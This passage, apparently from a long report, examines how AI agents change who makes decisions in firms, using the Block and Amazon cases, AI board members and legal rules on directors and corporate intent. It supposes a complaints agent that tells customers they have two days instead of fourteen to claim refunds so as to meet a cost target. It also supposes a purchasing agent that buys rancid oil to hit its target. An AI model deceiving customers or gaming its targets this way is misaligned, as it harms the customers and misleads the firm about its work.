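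The two can be separated if, as Ferrario and colleagues propose, an organization's identity depends on the history of its decisions. Each state must be reachable from the previous one by an action that the organization's rules permitted at the time. Members, posts, rules and even purposes can change in this way. The firm full of AI agents developed from the original through a series of decisions that the owner had the power to make. The firm across the road didn't, since nobody at the wholesaler decided to move it there.

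This is the most convincing of the proposals, but it is too strict about mistakes. The wholesaler would still have existed if the owner had appointed an agent without following the firm's procedure. Lasagni's treatment of structural change has the same problem. She argues that a committee can survive a switch from majority voting to unanimity if its charter allows both, but that if the charter forbids unanimity, the switch results in a different committee. It is more natural to say that the same committee broke its charter, because otherwise it is hard to see which committee committed the breach.

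It seems right to require only that each stage of the firm develop from the one before through decisions that people inside and outside treat as the firm's own, even if some of those decisions were irregular. The wholesaler would then survive losing its last person, and probably also having its posts merged, if the firm decided to merge them. With its posts merged, it would be the same company but no longer a collective agent.

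### When the last committed member leaves

Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment suggests a reason to think the wholesaler would end much earlier. *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert 2015) explains that people normally commit themselves jointly when each openly expresses readiness to do so and all of them know it. None of them can then cancel the commitment alone. According to a review of her book *A Theory of Political Obligation*, she holds that social groups exist because of such commitments among the people who make them up.

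If the wholesaler is a group of this kind, it would end once only one committed member was left. A joint commitment needs at least two members, so the owner couldn't keep one going by herself, even with eleven capable AI agents, unless the agents could commit themselves too.

Fine also treats members' thoughts as important. He writes that a group "is mirrored in the minds of its members", and that their shared thought of it as "our association" helps greatly to hold it together. In one of his examples, a university department has a rule that no committee may last more than a year without the department's consent. The members have to consent to keeping that particular committee. If AI agents that couldn't consent to anything took over the department, its committees would lapse within a year.

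The reply from structure is that commitment is only one of the things an organization can rest on. Lasagni, who draws here on the philosopher Katherine Ritchie, separates factors inside a group, such as its members' intentions and agreements, from factors outside it, such as laws, institutions and the attitudes of non-members. A band's structure may rest partly on its record contract. The wholesaler's may rest on its registration, its lease and its suppliers' willingness to treat its orders as binding, all of which could outlast the staff. (Luhmann never counted people as parts of an organization in the first place.)

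This reply seems to work for the wholesaler. A buyer who cared only about her wages could do her job without any commitment to her colleagues, and a firm full of such buyers would still be a firm. The reply works much less well for a religious order that rests on its members' vows, or for a reading circle. If AI agents replaced every member of a reading circle, they might go on discussing a novel every month, but the circle that the original members formed would no longer exist.

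Even the wholesaler would still need people outside it to keep treating it as a firm after the last person inside has left, if its structure depends on what suppliers, customers and officials recognize.

### Old promises, debts and blame

Lasagni points out that a group's responsibility for what it did in the past depends partly on whether it is still the same group. Suppose the last person leaves the wholesaler while it owes the flour mill £6,000. It has also promised one café not to raise prices for two years, and its former staff deliberately overcharged several other cafés.

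The debt is the simplest case, because it belongs to the company and the company still exists. If a company could cancel its debts by replacing its staff, any company in difficulty would have a strong reason to do so.

The promise binds the firm as well, but it is easier to lose. The sales manager may have made it by telephone and never written it down. A human successor might have heard about it from him over lunch, but an AI agent that has only the firm's records will raise the price if it needs to do so to meet its target. The café owner can fairly complain that the firm has broken its word, since forgetting a promise doesn't release the firm from it. Before each person leaves, the firm would do well to ask what they have promised and to whom.

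Blaming an organization takes more than showing that it is the same one that did wrong. If the firm is the same one that overcharged the cafés, it should refund them. But Storrs-Fox suggested that an organization grasps moral considerations through its human members, and this firm no longer has any. It could pay the refunds and send a well-written apology without anything in it understanding why the overcharging was wrong. The former staff keep their share of the blame after they leave, so a café owner who wants a sincere apology may have to seek it from the retired sales manager.

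## Does AI adoption move decisions up, down or out of human hands?

When a firm replaces people with AI, it also reassigns their decisions, and some of these can stay with people. When the wholesaler dismissed its three buyers, an AI agent took over the choice of suppliers. The operations manager could have made that choice if software had let her follow every order herself. Or the firm could have kept one buyer and provided better software, so that the buyer no longer needed to ask the manager about anything.

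### Three ways to move a decision

Suppose a buyer has to decide whether to accept a substitute brand of flour. She can work out the answer from old orders and complaints, which takes 30 minutes, or ask the operations manager, which takes 10. She asks, so the manager decides. If new software puts the orders and complaints on one screen and cuts her work to five minutes, she will decide for herself, so faster access to information moves the decision down. If the firm then adopts a messaging system that gets her the manager's answer in two minutes, she will go back to asking, and faster communication moves the decision back up.

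Better prediction can also move decisions up to head office. Head office often leaves decisions to local managers because they can better predict what is about to happen. If a model at head office can forecast a branch's sales better than the branch manager can, head office has less reason to leave the ordering to her. But the same forecast could make her more independent if she received it.

When an AI agent places purchase orders itself, neither the buyer nor the manager decides on each one. But whoever sets the agent's target influences thousands of orders. Individual decisions can therefore leave human hands while power over all of them moves up to whoever writes the agent's instructions.

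Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen have studied how information and communication technology affects who makes decisions in firms, and Labro, Lang and Omartian have studied predictive analytics and the authority of plant managers. These technologies mostly inform the people who decide, so research on them can't settle what happens when an AI agent acts by itself.

### When should the AI have the last word?

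*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority to this choice. A principal, such as the wholesaler's owner, lets either an AI system or a human employee make the final decision. The AI finds the owner's best option with probability E, at no extra cost. As in the original model, the employee is informed with probability e, which rises with effort, and the owner gains B from her own favourite option and αB from the employee's.

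Another number, β, measures how much the employee gets from the owner's favourite as a share of what he gets from his own. If he is informed and has the last word, he picks his own. Whoever doesn't have the last word reports what they know, and whoever has it follows that report if they know nothing themselves. The owner can then expect:

- EB + (1 − E)eαB if the AI decides
- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the employee decides

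If the employee worked equally hard under either arrangement, the owner would be better off by eE(1 − α)B with the AI in charge. The arrangements differ only when both the AI and the employee are informed, and then the AI picks what the owner wants. So in this model the only reason to let the employee decide is that he works harder when he has that power.

The employee's reward for learning about the options is proportional to 1 − Eβ if he decides and to 1 − E if the AI does. The second is smaller whenever β is below 1, because when the AI decides, his knowledge matters only if the AI has found nothing. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". Even when he makes the final decision, he works less hard as the AI improves, especially if he likes its suggestions.

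Suppose the owner chooses between a pricing clerk and an AI system, with B set at 100, α at 0.9 and β at 0.5. The cost of effort takes the same form as in Athey and colleagues' example, so the clerk's probability of being informed equals 1 − Eβ or 1 − E.

| AI's chance of finding the best price | Clerk's chance of being informed if he decides | Owner's gain if he decides | Clerk's chance of being informed if the AI decides | Owner's gain if the AI decides |
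|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 90 | | |
| 40% | 80% | 80 | 60% | 72.4 |
| 80% | 60% | 86 | 20% | 83.6 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 92.4 | 5% | 95.2 |

Suppose a clerk sets prices for a business owner. A mediocre AI leaves the owner worse off than no AI, even if the clerk makes the final decision, because he relies on it too much. She should let the AI decide only if it finds the best price at least about 89% of the time.

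The example is extreme, since the clerk always learns everything when he has no AI to lean on. If he would have been informed only 70% of the time without one, adding the 40% AI and leaving him in charge would raise the owner's gain from 63 to 68. So the example is a warning about what an AI can do to effort, but it doesn't establish that mediocre AI usually does harm. (The paper also prints a general condition for other costs of effort, which doesn't seem to follow from its own equations. Working from those equations, the case for the AI is stronger when the clerk's effort hardly depends on who decides.)

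Athey and colleagues describe four kinds of AI that a firm might want:

- Replacement AI is reliable enough to have the last word, and the firm keeps improving it until it needs no human help.
- Augmentation AI advises an employee who keeps the last word and whose effort falls only a little as the advice improves.
- Unreliable AI has the last word, but the firm deliberately makes it less capable than it could be so that people keep paying attention.
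- Antagonistic AI advises an employee who has the last word, and the firm biases it towards options he dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid them.

It would be strange to buy the last two, because the owner has other remedies if the clerk relies too much on good advice. He could have the clerk write down his own price before seeing the AI's, or pay him for the errors he finds. The model leaves out such remedies because it covers only who makes the final decision, although Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) quotes Athey as saying that firms need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs.

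The model's assumptions also favor the AI. Except in the version with bias, an informed AI always picks what the owner wants, whereas the wholesaler's purchasing agent met its target with oil that went rancid. The model contains no data, so a firm can't use it to estimate how much less effort its own staff would make.

### Which decisions suit an AI?

Firms can give different decisions to different parties. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) propose that firms consider how routine a decision is, how much harm a mistake would do, how clear the goal is and how limited the options are. They also ask what the firm has written down, since an AI system can't use a rule that only a foreman knows.

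Marx and colleagues give the example of a car factory that checks paintwork for defects. The AI can decide because the check is routine, the only answers are accept and reject, a mistake does little harm, and the factory has thousands of past examples. When a new kind of part arrives, a person should check the AI's work. Choosing where to build a new factory happens rarely and is hard to undo, so Marx and colleagues think people should keep that decision, though an AI could screen the possible sites. They also suggest that firms sometimes hand an automated task back to people so that they don't lose the skill. They illustrate their proposed framework with two examples but haven't tested it.

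In practice, firms may leave more decisions to an AI than such a framework would recommend. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. Slides with the same title (2017) suggest a reason. If a person's judgement gets worse as she watches more kinds of situation, it can make sense for her to watch only some and leave the rest to the machine.

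### Counting jobs is not counting decisions

Much of the news about AI and management is about jobs. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in the autumn of 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January (Fortune, 2026). Meta's AI team has 50 employees per manager (Fortune, 2026). We can't tell from these figures who now makes the decisions that managers used to make. If the wholesaler dismissed its operations manager, her decisions could go to the owner, the buyers or an AI agent, and the firm would have one less layer of management in each case.

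Research on the subject often measures things close to decisions rather than decisions themselves. Babina and colleagues studied AI investment and the shape of firms' hierarchies, and Hoffmann and colleagues studied coding assistants and project management. But a chief executive can make every decision in a firm with a flat hierarchy, and a programmer can spend less time on project management because somebody else now sets the priorities.

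Counts of tasks also don't show who makes the decisions. At the payments company Block, an internal tool called BuilderBot produces about 1,500 code changes a week, nearly 15% of all changes to the software Block's customers use (LatestLY's *Block BuilderBot* reports the company's figures). Engineers might have specified and checked every one of these changes, or none. The share of changes that a person reviews, which He and colleagues measured at another company, would be more informative.

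A more direct measure is how often a person's choice prevails when it differs from the software's proposal. Suppose a warehouse system proposes 200 staff moves in a shift, and the manager would have chosen differently in 30 of them. She still controls staffing if her choice prevails in 27 of those 30 cases, but the software controls it if hers prevails in only three, even though the staff and organization chart are the same. The firm would need to record her choice before she saw the proposal, because a manager who expects to be overruled may stop disagreeing.

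### Block's plan to do without middle managers

Block, which owns Square and Cash App, has gone further than most large companies in planning to reorganize around AI. Earlier in 2026 it began a restructuring that cut its workforce by more than 40% and cost $495 million, according to Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026).

*From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, by Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha, describes what is supposed to replace the management hierarchy. Dorsey is Block's chief executive, and Botha is a partner at the investment firm Sequoia who sits on Block's board. They say one leader can manage only three to eight people, so large organizations have added layers of managers to pass information up and instructions down, and each layer slows things. Block's staff work remotely and leave records of nearly everything they do, so Dorsey and Botha think an AI system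 can keep an up-to-date picture of the company, which they call a "world model", and give it to everyone directly.

A second system, the "intelligence layer", would combine Block's basic services into offers for particular customers. In their example, the system detects that a restaurant is about to run short of cash, puts together a short-term loan with adjusted repayments, and offers it before the owner has looked for one. They point out that no product manager decided to build this offer. When the system can't make an offer because Block lacks the necessary service, that service goes on the list of things to build next.

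People would have three kinds of role. Specialists would build and run parts of the system and make decisions about those parts without waiting for instructions. A "directly responsible individual" would own one problem for perhaps 90 days, such as why a certain group of merchants is leaving, and would have the authority to draw on several teams. "Player-coaches" would do technical work and help colleagues develop. Dorsey and Botha see no need for a permanent layer of middle managers, but they still want people to handle ethical decisions, unfamiliar situations and decisions where a mistake could be ruinous.

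As described, this plan moves decisions down to the specialists and out of human hands to the intelligence layer. It may also move some up. Dorsey and Botha don't explain who would choose if two directly responsible individuals wanted the same lending team in the same month, a choice a manager would once have made. If such disputes went to Dorsey, Block's most important decisions would be more centralized than before, even with fewer layers of management. Somebody also has to decide which loans the intelligence layer may offer and how much risk Block will take, and that person would influence far more customers than a product manager did.

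The essay says the change is in its "early stages" and reports no results. Lin (2026), in *AI Organizations Without Managers*, writes that the company has reduced its management to two or three layers and ultimately wants none, but this too is a claim about layers. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operating chief, expects AI agents to appear on organization charts (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) reports that in July Block released Buzz, a workspace that agents join as members and that logs each agent's actions under that agent's identity. Unlike a name on an organization chart, such a log would help an outsider find out which decisions the agents make.

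Dorsey says that Block now develops and ships products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could copy the approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In the third quarter, Block's gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier, while its spending on product development was 11% lower. So far, these figures make it hard to argue that the cuts crippled the company. But Observer reports that in November Block began selling companies a platform based on Buzz, which gives Dorsey a reason to present the experiment as a success. Higher profits also don't show who is making the decisions.

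### Amazon's warehouse managers and the off switch

At Amazon there is a visible dispute about who decides. The company has been testing software called Full Facility Load Balancing, which works out where a warehouse needs workers and proposes moving them between areas. It recalculates about every three minutes, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*. Business Insider, whose reports other outlets have relayed, obtained internal documents that projected savings of nearly seven million working hours and $193 million a year. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) notes that Amazon called these figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

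The software at first only gave advice. Some managers ignored the advice, so Amazon tried enforcing it. Soon after the first test, one warehouse manager asked for enforcement to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the Business Insider report. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to turn enforcement off for the time being.

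Managers complained that the software took workers away during brief dips in parcel numbers, moved them out of areas that urgently needed them and stopped managers from giving idle workers something to do. One said parcels were going round the building repeatedly instead of being dealt with the first time. Another asked whether the software took into account that a large, strong man was much better at chasing parcels than a small woman of 67.

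Amazon's documents explained the resistance differently, saying that some warehouses had kept more staff than they needed, hidden hours by editing time records or used loopholes to avoid the rules. The documents concluded that advice alone was not enough, because managers' changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. One of the project's measures of success for 2026 was fewer manual changes to staffing, and the company planned to limit how far managers could depart from the software's recommendations.

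Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the report was wrong. It said it was testing the technology at a small number of American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the software simply gave them better information. It said the complaints came from a few managers in a channel set up to collect criticism during the pilot and didn't reflect how the system works now, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports that Amazon is still adjusting the software in response to employees' suggestions before deciding whether to use it more widely. In June, however, Dagens PS reported a plan to introduce it at all of Amazon's robotic distribution centres in North America during the year.

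Amazon's statement and the documents could both be accurate if they describe different times, since a company can intend to enforce a system later while managers still have the final word. The pilot gives some support to Amazon's account, because enforcement stopped when a manager asked. But that manager had to ask a product manager. While enforcement was on, the people running the software had more say than the people running the warehouse over whether the warehouse could depart from the software's advice.

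The model of Athey and colleagues helps clarify the disagreement. If managers keep spare staff for their own convenience, their interests differ from the company's (a low α), which favours the software. If they know things about the work that the software doesn't (a low E), this favours the managers. Both seem likely to be true to some extent.

According to one of the documents, Amazon couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing it. This is partly right, because if managers reject a proposed move, nobody sees what it would have achieved. But the company could enforce the advice on some randomly chosen shifts and compare the hours worked and parcels handled with those on other shifts. Counting manual changes would be a poor substitute, because the number would fall whether the software improved or managers gave up or lost the power to object.

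Amazon had a similar dispute in 2019. That spring, according to BloombergQuint, executives told the managers of a warehouse known as BFI4 to rely on AutoFlow, a program that updated its staffing advice every 15 minutes. Managers could override it when something went wrong but were mostly told to leave it alone and let it learn from its mistakes. The head of the shipping department at the time said his team would have done better than the software, which at first also overreacted to small changes. This makes the later complaints more believable, but AutoFlow's early mistakes are weak evidence about a different system seven years later.

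### Why the direction differs

The Block and Amazon cases seem to point in opposite directions, in large part because the two companies want the technology to do different things.

| Decision | Who decided before | Who would decide now | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build one part of Block's system | Managers, or specialists with their approval | The specialists | Down |
| Which offer a Block customer gets | Product managers | The intelligence layer | Out |
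| Where an Amazon warehouse worker goes, if the software only advises | The warehouse manager | The warehouse manager | No change |
| The same, if Amazon enforces the advice | The warehouse manager | The software, with limits set centrally | Out and up |

Block's world model is meant to inform specialists, so it should let them decide more. Block's intelligence layer acts, so it takes decisions away from people. Amazon's software could do either, depending on a setting that a product manager can change in minutes. Knowing that a company has adopted AI, or even which program it has bought, is therefore not enough to predict who or what will make its decisions.

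Where decisions move also depends on the kind of work. Lin argues that AI removes the need for managers who mainly pass on information, but expects hierarchy to remain useful where tasks are standardized, such as in logistics networks. Amazon's plans fit this, except that its middle managers could keep their jobs but lose the power to make many decisions.

Companies can also take decisions back from AI. In March 2026, after problems with its shopping site, Amazon told engineers that it would add "controlled friction" to changes to the most important parts of the site. Fortune reports that code changes made with AI would get more scrutiny as a result. That same year, Amazon was also planning to limit managers' power to overrule software in its warehouses. A bad change to the site can do more damage than a staffing mistake in one warehouse, because it can stop customers everywhere from buying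 anything rather than delay some parcels.

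## Can an AI system sit on a board or run a company?

Amazon's warehouse software decides, at most, where people work during a shift. People still hold the top posts at the company. Its board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions and supervises the rest. A few organizations have announced that an AI system is now a director or chief executive, but it is hard to tell from the titles what the systems do. An AI "director" may have a vote, or it may only advise the people who decide or observe their meetings. An AI "chief executive" may or may not need someone's approval before its decisions take effect.

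### Titles and powers

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board and would vote on investments. VITAL was never a director under Hong Kong law, and the firm came to treat it as an observer. But the human members agreed to invest only when VITAL's analysis supported the deal, which effectively gave it a veto and therefore more power than a single vote.

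NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, named a virtual executive called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary in August 2022. Its announcement described Tang Yu partly as an analytical tool to support decisions, and PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* reports that people still made the major decisions. Clubic's *Ces anciens de Microsoft vont racheter une société* says the same of Mika, a humanoid robot that the rum maker Dictador called its chief executive. The Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC chose a more accurate title in 2024, when it appointed a system called Aiden Insight as a non-voting observer on its board.

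In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over public tenders to keep them free of corruption. However, the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a company that loses a tender can still hold a human politician to account.

### A vote that changes nothing

In *First in the Region* (2025), Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. The system analyses the board's decisions since 2008. According to the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI joined on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the seven meetings held by the end of the year.

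The fund's head of digitalization told reporters that SKAI gives an opinion on each item and then votes based on that opinion. He said it had voted for practically everything, as had the other members (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). So its vote has probably made no difference. When all seven human directors vote, an eighth vote can affect a simple majority only if they split four to three. SKAI's opinions may matter more than its vote, if the other members read them before deciding. SKAI may never have stopped anything, while VITAL could stop an investment without having a legal vote.

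The fund doesn't seem to have settled SKAI's status on the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it as one of eight members, but the four members the fund counts as independent are all human. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft share listing document for the fund's railway company, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice, says the board has eight people, which is correct only if SKAI is counted.

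### Skyfall's AI chief executive

The most serious attempt to give an AI system executive control comes from the start-up Skyfall AI. In July 2026 it announced that it was looking for a small software business to buy and turn into a fully autonomous company. It would spend up to $1 million, put its AI in charge of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and try to double revenue within six months. People would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents and filing taxes, according to PYMNTS.

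By 9 November Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses and put a network of agents called Steve in charge of them. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue had increased by 127.7% at one business, at another it was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to assess. These figures are Skyfall's own. More than doubling revenue in under four months is a good result, but it is easier for a very small business, and higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher profit.

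Skyfall AI calls Steve the world's first AI chief executive, but a human owner still sets the direction and makes the critical decisions. In July, the company described less human involvement. The title could still fit, since human chief executives also answer to a board that sets the direction and approves the largest decisions. Steve's power depends on which decisions count as critical and whether Steve itself classifies them.

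One incident suggests that Steve does more than advise. Two of its agents kept passing a website update back and forth, because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to make the change. Steve eventually changed its own rules, much as a manager reorganizes a department, and a coordinating agent now settles such disputes.

| System | Announced role | Power | Who had the last word |
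|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | Voting board member | Advice that the board agreed to treat as a veto | The human board members |
| Tang Yu | Chief executive | Advice | NetDragon's managers |
| Aiden Insight | Board observer | Advice during meetings | IHC's directors |
| SKAI | Voting board member | Advice and one vote | The human majority, and the government as sole shareholder |
| Diella | Minister | No independent legal power | Rama |
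| Steve | Chief executive | Day-to-day control | A human owner |

### Advice that breaks a tie

Most boards that use AI use it for advice. In *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), one administrator of board meetings says that for now it mostly summarizes papers and tidies up minutes. In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. The agent reportedly helps with agendas and analysis before meetings. Other directors have AI argue against proposals. One, at a company that often buys others, does this for every deal, which spares colleagues an awkward argument.

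Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. If six directors are split three to three and agree to do whatever the AI suggests, its suggestion determines the outcome even though it isn't a director.

A recruiter of directors told Birchall that he knew of boards that had given an AI system a seat and a vote, but that this was very uncommon. Boards seem to expect the question to come up more often. In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions should stay with people. Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though its chief executive thinks giving AI a formal vote would be dangerous.

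### Who may be a director

TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator told an association of minority shareholders that only a natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company or other legal person) may sit on the board of a joint-stock company, whoever owns the shares. The regulator added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal responsibility. SKAI stayed on the board anyway. Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026) reports that the government appointed a new head of the fund in December, after anti-corruption officers had detained his predecessor, who had presented the SKAI pilot, as a suspect.

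Section 141(b) of the corporation law in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. German law requires the same of those who manage a stock corporation. Section 155 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires only that at least one director be a natural person. Another company can hold a second seat, but an AI system can't, because it is neither a natural nor a legal person. That company must have a human director of its own, who could simply pass on an AI system's instructions.

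Other kinds of firm have looser rules. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, points out that American law lets legal persons manage noncorporate firms, such as partnerships. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a founder could set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. It is doubtful whether courts would accept this. Enriques and Zetzsche (2020), in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, consider such entities arguably fringe.

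### What a board may hand over

A board can delegate most of a company's work. Under section 141(a), a Delaware company's business must be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors may leave daily management to officers, who may use AI agents. But the board can't delegate some decisions, such as approving a merger agreement before it goes to the shareholders. British companies usually give their directors wide powers to delegate, but each director still owes the company independent judgement and reasonable care.

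Directors must also supervise the work they delegate. After a single trader's losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995, an English court held that directors who delegate must still know enough about the business to oversee it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of an ice cream maker to proceed after contaminated products killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. If the wholesaler were a Delaware company, its directors could let an AI agent choose every supplier, but they would need a way to find out if it bought contaminated flour.

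### A board that always agrees

Suppose the owner turns the wholesaler into a company, with herself, the finance manager and a retired banker as its directors. An AI system writes the papers for each meeting and makes a recommendation on every item. The directors read the papers and ask a few questions, and in five years they have approved every recommendation.

This board complies with the letter of the law in Delaware and Britain because its members are natural persons, they haven't given away their votes, and the minutes record their reasons. It may also comply with the spirit of the law if its members would have rejected a bad proposal. But if they couldn't have recognized one, they keep only formal authority, and the AI system has the real authority.

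The directors would be taking a bigger legal risk if they formally resolved to follow all the system's recommendations, because they would be promising not to use their judgement. A habit of agreeing with the system is much harder to challenge. Britain's Companies Act allows a company's constitution to authorize limits on directors' independent judgement, so the owner might write the system into the constitution, but the directors would still owe a duty of care.

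Directors would also breach their duties if they stopped reading the board papers, but the minutes might not show it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent after they approved the sale of their company based on a 20-minute talk, without reading the agreement. An AI system could give a board ninety pages of analysis and a list of sensible questions for every agenda item. Directors who had thought no harder than those in *Van Gorkom* would then have far better records to show a court.

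Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Because the law refers to persons, directors who rely on an AI system's report may be better protected if a finance manager presents it as her own. If she hasn't checked it, her role is nominal, and her signature makes the report look like human advice.

British law partly addresses this through its rules on shadow directors, people whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. An AI system can't be a shadow director because it isn't a person. But someone who secretly adjusts its recommendations, knowing the board will adopt them, might be one, and would then owe many of a director's duties. Ordinary professional advisers are exempt, and a company that merely sold the software would probably not count. The rules therefore help only when somebody is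 using the AI system to run the company.

### The case for AI managers

Rhee argues that if an AI system acquires self-awareness, agency and an intelligence of its own, the law could make it a legal person, as it has done with companies, and let it serve as a manager. He thinks this would be desirable only if the AI created more value as a manager than as a tool. Even then, he would allow AI managers only in private noncorporate firms, because corporations tend to be more consequential and their mistakes could do more harm to others.

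The self-awareness condition is odd given the comparison with companies, since a company doesn't have to be self-aware to be registered. In practice, it matters more whether the AI could pay for the harm it does and whether anyone could remove it. A firm's legal form is also only a rough guide to how much harm the firm can do. Rhee's rule would bar an AI from managing the wholesaler if the wholesaler were a corporation with twelve posts, but would allow one to run a private investment partnership that manages billions. A limit based on the firm's size or type of business would fit his reason better.

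John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller's *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020) considers how company law would have to change if AI replaced people at the top of companies. They expect this to start in subsidiaries with narrow tasks. Much of company law is meant to stop managers from serving themselves at the shareholders' expense. An AI manager might greatly reduce that problem, but it could also seriously harm outsiders while pursuing the company's goal. So Armour and Eidenmüller think the law would need to focus more on the goals companies set and the damage an algorithm could do.

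Even owners have good reason to be wary of an efficient AI manager. If told to raise the margin at any cost, it might use the worst methods, which a lazy human manager may never get round to trying.

### Whose interests does the system serve?

Enriques and Zetzsche doubt that AI would solve the older problem of self-serving managers. Their first example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that admitted to opening about 3.5 million accounts without customers' knowledge. They call it a "tech nirvana fallacy" to assume that a disinterested algorithm would have stopped this, because that compares imperfect people with supposedly perfect machines. People select the system, choose its data and can change how it works, and their conflicts of interest can get into its code. So Enriques and Zetzsche would ask whether the person who selects or controls the technology has a conflict of interest.

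Suppose the wholesaler rents a warehouse run by the owner's brother, and the owner tells the AI system on the board to give great weight to long relationships with contractors. The system recommends renewing the lease at a high rent. It gains nothing from the lease, but its advice benefits her family at the expense of the other shareholders. A human director who knew about the brother might have objected.

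SKAI raises the same problem. Samruk-Kazyna's directors must declare conflicts of interest and not vote where they have one. According to BAQ.KZ, a government ministry owns the language model behind SKAI. The fund's announcement says SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. None of this shows that SKAI favours the government or Kazakhtelecom. But if the fund wants to call SKAI independent, someone else needs to declare these connections on SKAI's behalf and test whether they bias it.

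However, a conflict may be easier to find in an AI system than in a person. The other shareholders could rerun the system on the same lease with the brother's name replaced by a stranger's and see whether its advice changes, which nobody can do with a human director. This is an advantage, but in the example the test would find nothing, because the owner's instruction favours all long-standing contractors. The shareholders would also need to see the instruction. Enriques and Zetzsche propose that board committees oversee such technology and that companies have to disclose how they use it in their governance, which would help shareholders get that access.

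### The board as a conscience

*Artificial Persons in the AI Age*, by the law professor Watson, focuses on conscience rather than conflicts of interest. Watson argues that a company's conscience can operate only in its board, and that a board run by AI might have none. But she also doubts that human boards have much of one, because directors don't bring all their values to meetings, are involved with the company only some of the time, and feel bound to increase its value. She therefore suggests that companies are already autonomous systems, and that replacing human directors with AI may be only a small further step. She thinks shareholders should perhaps answer for the harm their company does, whether people or algorithms govern it.

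Watson is right that directors' duties and incentives restrain their consciences. But the remaining difference between human and AI directors could still matter, because a conscience may be important only in the few cases where something is seriously wrong. If the wholesaler's board were about to approve selling contaminated flour, one director could refuse, resign or call the food safety authority, even if the other two outvoted her. An AI director could also be built to refuse, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened employee. But the people who control it could change it to comply before the next meeting. They would have to persuade, threaten or dismiss a human director, who could tell others what they had done.

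## What does a company intend and know in law when its AI agent acts?

Suppose the wholesaler's terms of sale give customers 14 days to claim a refund for spoiled goods. The complaints agent, which has a target for cutting the cost of refunds, starts telling customers they have only two days. It tells 300 customers this over six months, and many give up claims they could have made. None of the firm's four people reads its answers. The finance manager notices that refunds have fallen from £6,000 a month to £3,500 and assumes deliveries have improved.

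A café that lost £90 this way may be able to recover the money without proving what anyone at the wholesaler knew. But to prove deceit, it would have to show that the wholesaler knew the answer was false or didn't care whether it was true. Many serious offences and civil claims also require proof of a particular state of mind. Taking someone else's coat by mistake isn't theft, for example, and the law usually treats a deliberate lie as worse than a careless error, even if both cost the victim the same amount.

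Legislators can make a company liable without requiring proof of what it knew or intended. Australia's general ban on misleading conduct in business applies whether or not the business meant to mislead. But Bant (2022) points out in *Catching the corporate conscience* that Australian courts still consider what the business knew and intended when they decide how large a penalty to impose. She also doubts that liability without fault is a strong enough condemnation of serious misconduct. So courts still need a way to decide what a company knew and intended.

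### Looking for a person who knew

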